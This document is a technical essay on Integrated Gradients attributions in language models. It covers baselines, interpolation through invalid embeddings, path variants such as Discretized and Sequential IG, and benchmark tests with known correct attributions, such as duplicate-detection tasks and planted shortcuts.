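For example, suppose that at the actual input the vector and the update have equal lengths and are at right angles. Their sum is at 45 degrees to the update. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the angle is about 27 degrees, so roughly 40% of the turn happens in the second half of the path, where ordinary step counts are enough to capture it. The normalised copy still changes rapidly near zero, so a completeness gap remains possible, but it shouldn't account for nearly the whole change as it does in BERT.

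### Do attributions need to add up?

IG needs a baseline partly because completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *Interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends IG and started an argument about whether completeness is worth having.

The post concerns attribution between a network's hidden layers. It adds an axiom to the usual ones, requiring that if the coordinates are rotated so that a layer's activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis receives all the credit. Together, the axioms leave the straight path as the only option. They don't determine the baseline, and Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose one. The baselines of successive layers don't match if each is set to zero, which seems the natural choice, because many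 layers don't turn a zero input into a zero output. Average activations over a dataset don't match either, because the average of one layer is usually not what the network computes from the average of the layer before. With either choice, the scores don't add up consistently through the network.

One commenter was sceptical of the whole approach. They saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, an often uninteresting point, and thought no sensible method could satisfy completeness, whether in machine learning or in assigning credit for decisions generally. A defender asked whether this objection also applied to Shapley values and argued, without much confidence, that scores aren't really attributions unless there is some limit on their total.

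The defence of completeness is correct for claims about shares, such as "order accounts for a fifth of this prediction", which make sense only if the parts add up to a whole. Completeness also provides the check that exposes the failure in BERT. But Apollo Research itself drops completeness when it combines scores across a dataset by taking the square root of the mean squared score, and it reports that this works in practice.

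Giving up completeness wouldn't remove the need for a baseline. Ablation, the usual alternative, replaces one feature and records the change in output, so the replacement is also a baseline. Plain gradients don't need one, but they always give a token and its position the same score.

Another commenter asked whether IG was just a slower version of ablation. For a single feature, it is. The defender answered that IG becomes faster when there are many pairs of features to score, because for two layers with $d$ features each, ablation needs about $d^2$ runs of the model, while IG needs about $d$ times the number of steps. This saving does not apply to a sentence with eight positions.

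The position scores under shuffling sum to the output for the actual order minus the average output over all orders. This total is enough to show whether order mattered at all, and computing it doesn't require any gradients. For eight tokens, it takes 40,320 model runs, one per order, instead of 40 million gradients. A random sample of orders takes far fewer runs, and every input is a real sequence of words. IG is needed only to divide the total among the positions.

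## Interpolating through inputs that no sequence produces

In a model without a causal mask, a shuffled sentence is a valid baseline for word order. But Integrated Gradients (IG) computes nearly all its gradients at points along the straight line between that baseline and the actual sentence. At these points, each position vector is a blend of two real ones, and no sequence of tokens produces such a blend.

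It helps to keep three possible faults apart:

- **Invalid baseline.** The starting point is something like a vector of zeros. The scores then add up to a comparison with the model's response to an input that means nothing.
- **Invalid points between valid ends.** By completeness, the total of the scores depends only on the two ends, so it is still correct. Only the way IG divides it can go wrong.
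- **Unusual sequences.** "Film the good very is" consists of valid vectors, but the model's response to it may be a poor guide to ordinary English.

### Halfway between two positions

The sine and cosine vectors of the original transformer show how far a blend can be from any real position. In a pair of coordinates with frequency $f$, position $a$ has the values $(\sin fa, \cos fa)$, a point on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of positions $a$ and $b$ is

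$$\tfrac12\big(\sin fa + \sin fb,\; \cos fa + \cos fb\big) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{f(a-b)}{2}\Big)\,\Big(\sin\frac{f(a+b)}{2},\; \cos\frac{f(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The vector on the right is the pair for position $(a+b)/2$. The factor in front shrinks it and sometimes reverses it. For positions 0 and 6:

| Frequency | Factor | Midpoint of 0 and 6 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | (0.28, 0.91) | (0.30, 0.96) |
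| 0.5 | 0.07 | (0.07, 0.01) | (1.00, 0.07) |
| 1 | −0.99 | (−0.14, 0.98) | (0.14, −0.99) |

At the lowest frequency, the midpoint between the embeddings of positions 0 and 6 is close to the embedding of position 3. At 0.5 radians per position, it is almost zero. At 1 radian per position, it points away from position 3 and is close to both endpoints, because six positions span nearly a full turn of the circle. The midpoint therefore matches no single position across all the sine-cosine pairs.

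With all 512 coordinates, the midpoint between the vectors of positions 0 and 6 is about 5.8 from each of them and 7.4 from the vector of position 3. The vectors of neighbouring positions are only 3.7 apart. Of the seven positions from 0 to 6, position 3 has the vector farthest from the midpoint.

The other points between the two embeddings don't match any real position either. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the squared length of a sine-cosine pair is $1 - 4\alpha(1-\alpha)\sin^2(f(a-b)/2)$, whereas every real position has length 1, so the path cuts across the circle. Learned position embeddings have no such formula, but there is no reason to expect a third row of the table to lie exactly on the line between two others.

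If the baseline swaps the position vectors of "doctors" and "lawyers", both nouns have the same position vector, $\tfrac12(p_1 + p_4)$, halfway along the path. A model without a causal mask then has no information about which noun comes first.

### The argument from invalid points

The case against IG on these grounds has four steps:

1. IG averages gradients at points between the baseline and the input.
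2. The model's training never included such points.
3. The model's gradients there need not reflect its behaviour on real inputs.
4. The scores may therefore be unfaithful.

Integrated Gradients (IG) mostly evaluates gradients at inputs that no sequence produces. With 300 steps and a valid baseline, 299 of the gradients usually come from such inputs. BERT with a joint zero baseline is an exception, because layer normalisation gives the rest of the model nearly the same input at almost every point on the path as it gets from the actual sequence. The resulting scores were still useless, so using valid points is not enough to make IG faithful.

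The second premise, that the model was not trained on the interpolated points, is also mostly true. Dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during BERT's training, exposes the model to slightly damaged embeddings but not to blends of two words' embeddings. Training with masked words, as Madsen and colleagues do, doesn't include the points between the mask's embedding and a word's either.

A small example shows why the third premise is at least possible. Let two features each be absent (0) or present (1), so that only four inputs are valid. The functions below have the same output on all four, and IG starts from (0, 0) to explain the output at (1, 1):

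| Function | IG score of $a$ | IG score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $a^2b$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| $a^9b$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

These functions agree on every valid input, so training on valid inputs does not determine which of them a network learns. Shapley values use only the four valid inputs, so they give 0.5 to each feature in every row.

The attributions in the example sum to the correct total every time. If only one feature changed between the baseline and the input, its attribution would equal the whole change in output, by completeness, whatever points lay on the path. Invalid points can therefore do harm only when several features change together. The example doesn't show that language models behave like $a^9b$.

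### How language models respond to blended words

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a blend of "apples" and "bananas" and varied the blend from all "apples" to all "bananas". When the prompt asked whether the blend was red, Llama 3 shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no". When it asked whether the blend was a fruit, the answer was "yes" throughout. When it asked for the blend's most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models favoured "green" in the middle, but "red" at the apples end and "yellow" at the bananas end.

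They then ran a larger test with 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions about each pair. They took 40 steps between the two words and kept only the 59% of cases where the two sentences had the same number of tokens.

| Model | Steepest slope | Cases outside the range of the two ends by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.0 | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.1 | 22% |
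| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10% |
| Phi 3 Medium | 9.3 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 23% |

The slope is relative to the output's total range along the path. On a path of length 1, an even change would give a slope of 1, and a jump within a single step would give about 40. The outputs therefore change without sudden jumps, but most of the change happens on a fairly short stretch. In about a fifth of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" also rises above or falls below both of its endpoint values. The models' behaviour between two words isn't random, but it isn't a simple mixture of their behaviour at the two words.

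When only one word moves, such an excursion doesn't affect its IG attribution, because the rise and subsequent fall in the score for "green" cancel in the sum. When several words move at once, IG can attribute the rise to one word and the fall to another.

The experiment by Marro and colleagues is the best direct evidence on the third premise, but it leaves a lot open. They blended one word at a time with a similar word rather than a baseline. They measured outputs, which give only the sum of the words' contributions when several words move along the path. They did not blend position vectors, which none of the six models has at the input.

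Marro and colleagues' most relevant test of positions used GPT-2. They shifted all the tokens in a sentence by the same number of places, and the most likely next token stayed the same for moderate shifts. But every token still had a real position vector, and the distances between tokens didn't change.

Other evidence on how evenly models respond is indirect and mixed. *Matryoshka attribution* reports that variants of IG agree strongly on the ranking of a model's internal components, and infers that activations change fairly evenly as the input moves along the path. But the variants would also agree if they shared an error, and the inference can't hold for BERT with a joint zero baseline.

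*Jacobian Scopes*, by contrast, attributes IG's poor results to the path from a zero baseline. But its version of IG scores each token by the length of a vector, so positive and negative coordinates can't cancel and the scores lose completeness. This scoring method may partly explain the poor results.

### Chance in the unfamiliar regions

The usual objection to testing a model on unfamiliar inputs is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was odd. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that there is no ambiguity for one trained model, because replacing the features changed its prediction.

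Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but where there was no data, the model's response depends on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. For example, suppose a BERT classifier predicts the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, an input that never appears in the training data. Every explanation then compares the model's output for a word with an output that the training data did not determine.

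The same reasoning applies to points on a path. Two training runs could end with $ab$ and $a^9b$, behave identically on text and receive different IG scores. A useful check is to compute the scores for several models that differ only in their random seed. If the models agree on real text but their scores differ, the scores partly reflect chance.

Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the model on inputs like those used to compute explanations. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. Before this training, the choice of replacement for removed tokens mattered a lot. With BERT on a sentiment dataset, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens.

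This remedy doesn't work for word order. Training on shuffled copies with their original labels would teach the model to ignore order, when the explanation is meant to test whether order matters to the model. Blended positions would also remain unfamiliar to the model, because training would add only the shuffled sentences.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same weakness, because they also depend on the model's response to inputs with missing words. For one search method, comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points after the extra training. In the main comparison, IG did worse than a random search on all five datasets, but this was unfair to IG because the random search tries many explanations and keeps whichever scores best on the test.

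### DNA, where the valid inputs are known

DNA models make it easier to see which part of a gradient the data determine. The input usually has four numbers at each position, one each for A, C, G and T. The letter present gets a 1 and the others get 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0).

The four numbers always add up to 1, so the training data contains no inputs with a different sum. The gradient can therefore contain any multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) without affecting a prediction on real DNA. For example, the gradients (0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) and (5.7, 5.2, 5.4, 5.3) are compatible with the same predictions, but gradient times input gives an A a score of 0.7 with the first and 5.7 with the second.

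The correction is to subtract the average of the four entries. Both gradients then become (0.3, −0.2, 0, −0.1).

IG doesn't need this correction if its baseline is another valid sequence. Replacing a G with an A changes the input by (1, 0, −1, 0), which sums to zero, so any constant added to every component of the gradient cancels. The score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 with one gradient and 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3 with the other. With an all-zero baseline, the change is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the constant stays in the score.

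Position embeddings work similarly. BERT's 512 position vectors can't span a space of 768 dimensions, so the gradient can have components in directions that no change of position moves the embedding. A baseline from the position table removes the influence of these components on the attribution. But with either this baseline or the gradient correction, IG still takes gradients at interpolated inputs that no sequence produces. For example, halfway from G to A, the input is half of each letter, so even a corrected gradient there is not the gradient at any real DNA sequence.

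### Discretized IG

One repair bends the path of each token towards real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, start from the input word and work back to the baseline, for which they use the padding token:

1. Take the current word's 500 nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as the anchor.
3. Adjust the anchor until every coordinate lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Coordinates already in that range stay as they are. Each of the others becomes the word's value moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
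4. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and continue from the anchor.

The steps no longer have equal lengths, so the sum multiplies each gradient by the distance to the next point. For coordinate $j$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(x^k)\,\big(x_j^{k+1} - x_j^k\big)$$

There are two strategies for choosing the anchor. MAXCOUNT takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range, and GREEDY takes the one that the adjustment moves least. For example, let the word be (4, 4, 4), the baseline (0, 0, 0) and $m = 4$:

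| Neighbour | Coordinates in range | After adjustment | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 6) | 2 | (3, 2, 3) | 3.0 |
| (3, 4.2, 4.1) | 1 | (3, 3, 3) | 1.6 |

MAXCOUNT chooses the upper neighbour and GREEDY chooses the lower one. After adjustment, neither vector is the embedding of a real word, and (3, 3, 3) is a point that standard IG would use.

The adjusted points are closer to real word embeddings than IG's points are, but still not very close. For DistilBERT on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the average distance to the nearest word embedding was 0.344 for IG and 0.227 for MAXCOUNT.

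Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sentiment datasets and found that Discretized IG beat the other methods in eight of the nine combinations. One of their measures was log-odds, the change in the log-probability of the original answer after hiding the top 20% of words. Lower is better. For DistilBERT on SST2, the log-odds were −0.950 with IG and −1.259 with MAXCOUNT.

The results give little support for the idea that the scores are better because the points are closer to words. MAXCOUNT's points were closer than GREEDY's in all nine combinations, yet GREEDY had the better log-odds in seven. Sanyal and Ren report an average correlation of 0.32 between distance and log-odds, but they computed each combination's correlation from only three methods, and the values ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

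They also tried choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB reviews, this moved log-odds from −0.446 to −0.834, about nine-tenths of the way to the best result of −0.878. Most of that gain therefore does not require a path that passes near relevant words.

Unlike with standard IG, adding steps doesn't reliably make Discretized IG more accurate. Going from 10 to 300 steps reduced the completeness gap from 8.1% to 0.7% for standard IG but increased it from 2.3% to 11.0% for Discretized IG, because more steps produce a different and longer path. Sanyal and Ren can reduce the gap by inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points, but these midpoints, like the interpolated points in standard IG, don't correspond to words.

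The problem would remain even if every anchor were a real word, because words are separate points and a continuous path has to cross the empty space between them. IG needs small steps for its sum to be accurate, and small steps from one word to another necessarily land on invalid points.

The adjustment in step 3 is at least avoidable. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) points out that the integral doesn't require each coordinate to move in only one direction. A path could follow straight segments between the anchors and still satisfy completeness.

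### Uniform Discretized IG

Discretized IG chooses each anchor from the neighbourhood of the previous one, so its path can deviate far from the straight line. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) limits this by placing evenly spaced points on the line and using GREEDY or MAXCOUNT to choose an anchor from the neighbours of each point. It then adjusts the anchors' coordinates as before, so the adjusted points aren't real embeddings either.

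Their median completeness gaps were 15% to 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for Discretized IG. Both ranges are well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues consider accurate enough. The figures for Discretized IG are also much higher than Sanyal and Ren's. For DistilBERT on SST2 with one round of extra midpoints, Sanyal and Ren report a gap of 3.7%, while Sinha Roy and Kundu report 33%, so the two papers may define the percentage differently.

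On DistilBERT and SST2, Sinha Roy and Kundu's method improved log-odds to −1.653, from −1.229 for Discretized IG. But their method changes the baseline as well as the path, starting from the mask token instead of padding. Their figures for standard IG on SST2 match Sanyal and Ren's padding results to three decimal places. Crediting the gain to the path would require comparing both paths from the same baseline.

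### The same paths from two baselines

Enguehard's experiments make that comparison for standard and Discretized IG, using the same three models and three datasets as Sanyal and Ren. The log-odds for DistilBERT on SST2 were:

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IG | −0.954 | −1.96 |
| Discretized IG | −1.222 | −1.69 |
| Sequential IG | −1.993 | −2.02 |

Across all models, datasets and measures, Discretized IG was better than standard IG in 25 of 27 comparisons with a padding baseline, which confirms the original result, but standard IG was better in 26 of 27 with a mask-token baseline. Changing the baseline of standard IG helped more than changing its path.

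Standard IG from the mask token did better than Uniform Discretized IG's published figure of −1.653. It was ahead in 15 of 18 comparisons across the two models and three datasets that both papers cover. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the results come from separate papers and, for IMDB, from different samples of reviews. But they leave little reason to think that the uniform path caused the improvement.

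Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of word embeddings may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. That seems right about their fix, Discretized IG. But it doesn't show that gradients at invalid points are reliable, because Discretized IG also takes its gradients at invalid points. It also doesn't settle which baseline is best, because Enguehard compared only padding and mask tokens.

### Sequential IG

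Enguehard is concerned that moving all the words at once may produce a sentence that means something quite different from the original, since halfway along the path every word is a blend of the mask and its actual value. Sequential IG therefore moves each word separately from the mask to its actual value while all the others keep theirs. It then divides all the scores by their norm, which doesn't affect the ranking.

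It beat standard IG in 23 of the 27 comparisons with the mask baseline. It needs a full path for every word, so scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews on a single graphics processor took about five days for BERT and another five for RoBERTa.

Most of this computation is unnecessary, because each exact score, before the final division, is the drop in output from masking that word alone. For a 25-word sentence, using 50 steps per word requires 1,250 gradients to approximate scores that 26 forward passes would give exactly.

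Enguehard attributes the method's better results to blended sentences that stay closer to the original meaning, but the blended sentences have no effect on the exact scores. The results instead show that masking words one at a time predicts fairly well what happens when several are missing, and usually better than IG does.

Sequential IG avoids invalid points in this sense, because the exact score depends only on two inputs made of real tokens. However, the scores for different words don't have to add up to the total change in the model's output. Suppose a review contains "good" and "great", and either word alone is enough for a positive answer. Masking one leaves the answer unchanged, so both words get zero. If the answer needs both words, each gets the full change, and the scores add up to twice the effect.

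Enguehard also lists symmetry as a property that is lost, and gives the example of a model in which two words are interchangeable and identical. But masking either word gives the same output, so their scores are equal and the example doesn't show a violation.

### An independent comparison

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, compared standard and Sequential IG again while testing a method of their own. They used BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with five measures on each of four datasets:

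| Dataset | Comparisons won by Sequential IG |
|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 15 of 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, sentiment | 12 of 15 |
| AG News, topic | 6 of 15 |
| Emotion recognition | 4 of 15 |

Enguehard tested Sequential IG only on sentiment, where its advantage holds up well. The advantage disappears on the other two tasks, so it is not a general result about language models.

Barkan and colleagues' own method, Randomized Path-Integration, interpolates attention scores instead of embeddings. It draws 24 random baselines and keeps the attribution that scores best on the evaluation measure being used. On Rotten Tomatoes with BERT, this gave a sufficiency of −0.019, where lower is better, compared with 0.183 for IG. With a single random baseline it scored 0.254, worse than IG, so the advantage comes from testing many attributions and keeping the best. The method can therefore explain the same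 prediction differently for different measures. It also doesn't separate words from positions, because an attention score combines them.

### Weighting the line instead of bending it

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line and draws many baselines from it. The effect is easy to work out if it draws them uniformly. Let $g_i(s)$ be the gradient at place $i$ when the path is a fraction $s$ of the way to the input. A baseline at fraction $t$ contributes the gradients from $t$ to 1, and averaging over $t$ gives

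$$(e_i - e_i')\cdot\int_0^1\!\!\int_t^1 g_i(s)\,ds\,dt \;=\; (e_i - e_i')\cdot\int_0^1 s\,g_i(s)\,ds$$

Gradients now get almost no weight near the original baseline and full weight near the input. This may help if the model behaves worst near the baseline. However, the gradients are still taken at the same blends of baseline and input, and the scores now add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path.

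### Repairing the path of the positions

Discretized, Uniform Discretized and Sequential IG change the path of the token embeddings but not that of the positional embeddings. It isn't obvious that their ideas would work for positions.

Anchors would help to some extent. For example, a path from position 0 to position 6 could go through positions 1 to 5 in turn. With the original transformer's vectors, this path would stay within about 1.9 of a real position, whereas the straight line gets as far as 5.8 away. A path could also follow the sines and cosines through fractional positions, which keeps every sine-cosine pair at length 1. Both paths would satisfy completeness.

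However, each word in a sentence needs its own position. If "doctors" moves from position 1 to position 4 while "lawyers" moves from 4 to 1, both have the same position halfway through. Each noun's position vector is reasonable on its own, but no sentence has two words in the same position.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes the same problem in genetics. Replacing every coordinate on a path with a valid genotype value still gives combinations that no observed person has. The paper's method avoids this by running the path through the genotypes of people in the dataset.

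Sequential IG varies one word at a time, but doing the same with positions fails for a similar reason. A word can change while its neighbours stay the same, whereas moving one token to an occupied position puts two tokens there and leaves its old position empty. The smallest valid change swaps two tokens and leaves the rest in place.

The path could instead consist entirely of real sentences. It would start from a shuffled order and swap two neighbouring tokens at a time until it restored the actual order, with the change in output recorded at each swap. These changes add up to the difference in output between the two orders, and no step needs a gradient. Eight tokens need at most 28 swaps. But each change results from moving two tokens, so giving half to each is only a convention, and the result depends on the sequence of swaps. Averaging over many sequences would reduce that dependence,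 but it would require more model runs on sentences that are valid but very odd.

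## Tests where the correct attribution is known

The arguments about baselines and invalid points show how Integrated Gradients (IG) could go wrong on word order, but checking whether it does so in a trained model requires knowing the correct attribution in advance. The duplicate tasks of Lu and Datta come close to meeting this requirement. A model that can tell almost perfectly whether the first two symbols in a row of eight match has to use those two symbols and their positions, so a faithful method should attribute the decision only to them.

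Lu and Datta used the tasks to check gradient attributions to position embeddings against a known answer. This seems to be the only direct test of its kind.

### Scoring the two embeddings

Each of the three tasks had 400,000 sequences, with 1% kept for testing. Each task also had five two-layer transformers with different random seeds and 512-dimensional embeddings. The explanations covered 1,000 test sequences that begin with a duplicate, such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, for which the right answer is "yes" in all three tasks. The explained output was the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

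A gradient method can give such a sequence 16 scores, one for each token embedding and one for each position embedding. Lu and Datta treated these as scores for the occurrence and order features that their Shapley method uses. They tried saliency and two versions of IG with 1,000 steps. Both versions used zero vectors as the baseline for the tokens. One also used zero vectors for the positions, and the other used shuffled position vectors, going through all the orders or stopping once the scores converged.

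The correct answer is a list of ones and zeros. For "begins with a duplicate", the first two symbols get a 1 for occurrence and a 1 for order, and everything else gets 0. The table gives the correlation of each method's scores with this list, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation:

| Method | All 16 features | The 8 occurrence features |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive Shapley, absolute | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
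| Order-sensitive Shapley, relative | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Ordinary Shapley | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Saliency | 0.40 ± 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.61 |
| IG, zero position baseline | 0.05 ± 0.36 | 0.55 ± 0.55 |
| IG, shuffled position baseline | 0.12 ± 0.27 | 0.52 ± 0.61 |

Across all 16 features, IG's scores are almost unrelated to the correct attributions. IG also does poorly on the occurrence features, where ordinary Shapley values are nearly perfect, so the problem is not limited to position.

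### What the averages hide

Ordinary Shapley values include no order scores, so Lu and Datta entered zeros for them. With perfect token scores, this gives a correlation of 0.65 on the two tasks where order matters and 1 on "any duplicate". Across the three tasks, the mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.16, almost exactly the figures in the table's row for ordinary Shapley values. The spreads in the table therefore seem to include differences between the tasks, and a method can reach an average correlation of 0.76 without scoring order.

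The correlations for the gradient methods vary very widely. No correlation can exceed 1, so an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.55 means that some of the individual correlations are negative. IG must have found the two 1s quite well in some cases and given them less attribution than the rest of the input in others.

For saliency, it is possible to work out roughly where the failures were. Saliency gives a token and its position the same score, so its 16 scores are the same eight numbers twice. On the two tasks where order matters, the correct answer also repeats itself, and both correlations must be equal. On "any duplicate", the correct order scores are all zero, which makes the correlation over 16 features 0.65 times the correlation over eight. Let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the average occurrence correlations on "begins with a duplicate", "adjacent duplicate" and "any duplicate".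 If the tasks have equal weight,

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{3} = 0.35, \qquad \frac{r_1 + r_2 + 0.65\, r_3}{3} = 0.40$$

These give $r_3 \approx -0.43$ and an average of about 0.74 for $r_1$ and $r_2$. Saliency apparently did fairly well on both tasks that depend on order and did worse than chance on the one that doesn't. This is only a reconstruction from two rounded averages, and Lu and Datta do not report the gradient results by task. It also assumes that the model adds the two embeddings without rescaling either.

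No such calculation works for IG, because its token and position scores differ. When the order features are included, IG's correlation drops from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of a method that leaves them at zero drops from 0.99 to 0.76. The position scores therefore seem to have a problem in addition to the one that affects the tokens.

### How the test defines the correct answer

The test's choice of correct answer favours absolute Shapley values, the winning method. For "begins with a duplicate", the test expects the order credit to go to the first two symbols alone, which is correct only under the absolute intervention. Absolute Shapley values apply exactly this intervention, so their score of 0.96 mainly confirms that the models learned the rules and that the sampling was good enough. Relative Shapley values spread the order credit evenly over all eight symbols, which is correct by their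 own definition but counts as an error in this test.

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated family of changes to the input, and here the correct answer and the best-scoring method are based on the same family. IG with a zero baseline measures the effect of replacing the input with zero vectors, and nobody has worked out the correct scores for that change.

This objection has limits, because people who ask about word order usually want to know what would happen if the words were reordered, and a method that can't predict this isn't much use to them. It is also weaker for the tokens. Replacing either 1 with another symbol changes the answer on every task, so most people would expect both 1s to stand out.

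Lu and Datta also do not state how they turned a gradient of 512 numbers into one score, and this choice can change the results completely.

### Three proposed reasons

Lu and Datta offer three "potential reasons" for the poor results, which their experiment doesn't test separately:

- Following a gradient is not a faithful way of removing an order feature.
- A fixed position baseline produces an invalid sequence, and the shuffled baseline does not easily converge.
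- Both versions of IG move continuously between position embeddings, although only a few points in that space stand for real positions.

The point about removal may well be true, but it can't explain why IG did worse than saliency on all 16 features, because it applies most directly to saliency.

Shuffling raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.12, a difference much smaller than the spreads. The gain should have been large if an invalid position baseline were the main problem. But this comparison can't rule out an invalid baseline as the cause, because the tokens still start from zero vectors, so the starting point is invalid in both versions. Slow convergence can't fully explain the poor scores, because the version with zero positions needs no shuffling and its token scores were about as poor.

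Invalid points along the path could affect both tokens and positions, which makes this the most promising of the three. Testing it would require keeping the path's endpoints fixed and changing only the points between them, which none of the runs does. The Shapley methods also differ from IG in their endpoints, because they replace a token with a random real symbol instead of a zero vector.

### A baseline full of duplicates

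Another possible explanation, which is not from the literature and which nobody seems to have tested, is that the model already answers "yes" at the baseline. The task is to detect duplicates, and a zero baseline gives every token the same vector. The model may therefore treat the baseline as a row of eight identical tokens, which begins with a duplicate and has duplicates in adjacent positions and everywhere else.

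By completeness, the IG scores would then sum to almost zero. Positive scores would have to cancel negative ones, and there would be no reason to expect the two 1s to score highest.

Whether this happens depends on how the model compares symbols. Suppose that each symbol's embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Two simple rules for comparing the first two symbols are

$$A = w_1 \cdot w_2, \qquad B = 1 - \tfrac12 \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert^2$$

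Both give 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so they agree on every possible row of symbols. Their attributions for the row 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 do not agree:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the zero baseline | 0 | 1 |
| IG score of each 1, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0 |
| IG score of each 1, baseline of two other, different symbols | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saliency of each 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule B measures the distance between two symbols. When both are 1, they stay equal at every point on the path from the zero baseline, so the distance never changes and IG attributes nothing to either symbol. With a baseline of two different symbols, IG gives the correct attribution for both rules.

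Shuffling the positions in the baseline would not help. If all the tokens are zero, a classifier that averages its final vectors gives the same output for every shuffle. When tokens and positions move together from the baseline to their actual values, the scores therefore have the same total for every shuffle, equal to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the actual input and for a row of zero tokens. Lu and Datta seem to have moved them together, because the choice of position baseline changed the occurrence correlation from 0.55 to 0.52. This couldn't have happened if the tokens had moved alone, with the positions at their true values.

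The explanation would fit the wide spreads, since training from different seeds could produce different ways of comparing symbols. But it is only a possibility, because the model never saw zero vectors in training and may give any answer to them. The reconstructed saliency figures also count against a pure version of rule B on the two tasks where order matters, since under that rule the 1s would have no saliency.

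If the explanation is right, much of the failure is specific to these tasks, because a row of blanks is a perfect example of duplication but not of a positive film review.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

The easiest check is the model's output for the zero baseline. If it is close to the output for the actual row, the total attribution must be near zero. The duplicate explanation also predicts that rows without duplicates, where the answer is "no", should get a large negative total from the same baseline. Lu and Datta do not report the completeness gap, which would show whether 1,000 steps were enough.

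The next step would be to vary the token baseline so that validity and duplication come apart:

| Token baseline | Valid tokens | Contains duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | No | Yes |
| Eight copies of one symbol | Yes | Yes |
| Eight different random vectors | No | No |
| Eight different symbols | Yes | No |

If duplication is the cause, IG should identify the two 1s with either of the last two baselines and miss them with either of the first two. If invalid vectors are the cause, IG should identify them with distinct real symbols as the baseline and miss them with random vectors. A baseline of eight copies of one symbol can't distinguish the two causes on its own, because the model should answer "yes" to it as well.

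Testing the points along the path requires valid inputs at both ends. For the tokens, one end could be a row of eight different symbols and the other the actual row. The test could then compare IG with Shapley values computed between the same two rows, which use only the 256 mixtures of real symbols. Both methods would explain the same change in output, so any disagreement would come from how they divide it. For the positions, the tokens should keep their true values while the position vectors start from a shuffled order. Running all 40,320 orders for a few rows would show how much of the error is due to sampling.

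Finally, the results should be reported separately for each task and seed, and for more than one way of reducing a gradient to a score. The networks are tiny by current standards, so all of this would take little compute.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Rows of symbols are very different from language. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead used film reviews from SST2 and IMDB, along with a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They modified this text to include a rule that a classifier was bound to learn.

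One of their rules depends on the order of two new vocabulary tokens, #0 and #1, which they inserted together into copies of real texts. The label is 0 if #0 comes first and 1 if #1 does. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. To stop the model from relying on either token alone, they also inserted just one of the two into some of the original texts without changing the labels.

The other two rules ignore order. In one, a single token determines the label, and in the other, that token counts only if a second special token appears somewhere in the text.

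Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text contained the shortcut, BERT averaged 99.9% accuracy. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Adding the shortcut to the training data lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 points.

A faithful method should rank the planted tokens at the top. For the rule about order, precision is the share of the two highest-ranked tokens that belong to the planted pair. The results for BERT were:

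| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the coordinates | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, zero baseline, logit or probability | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask baseline, logit | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
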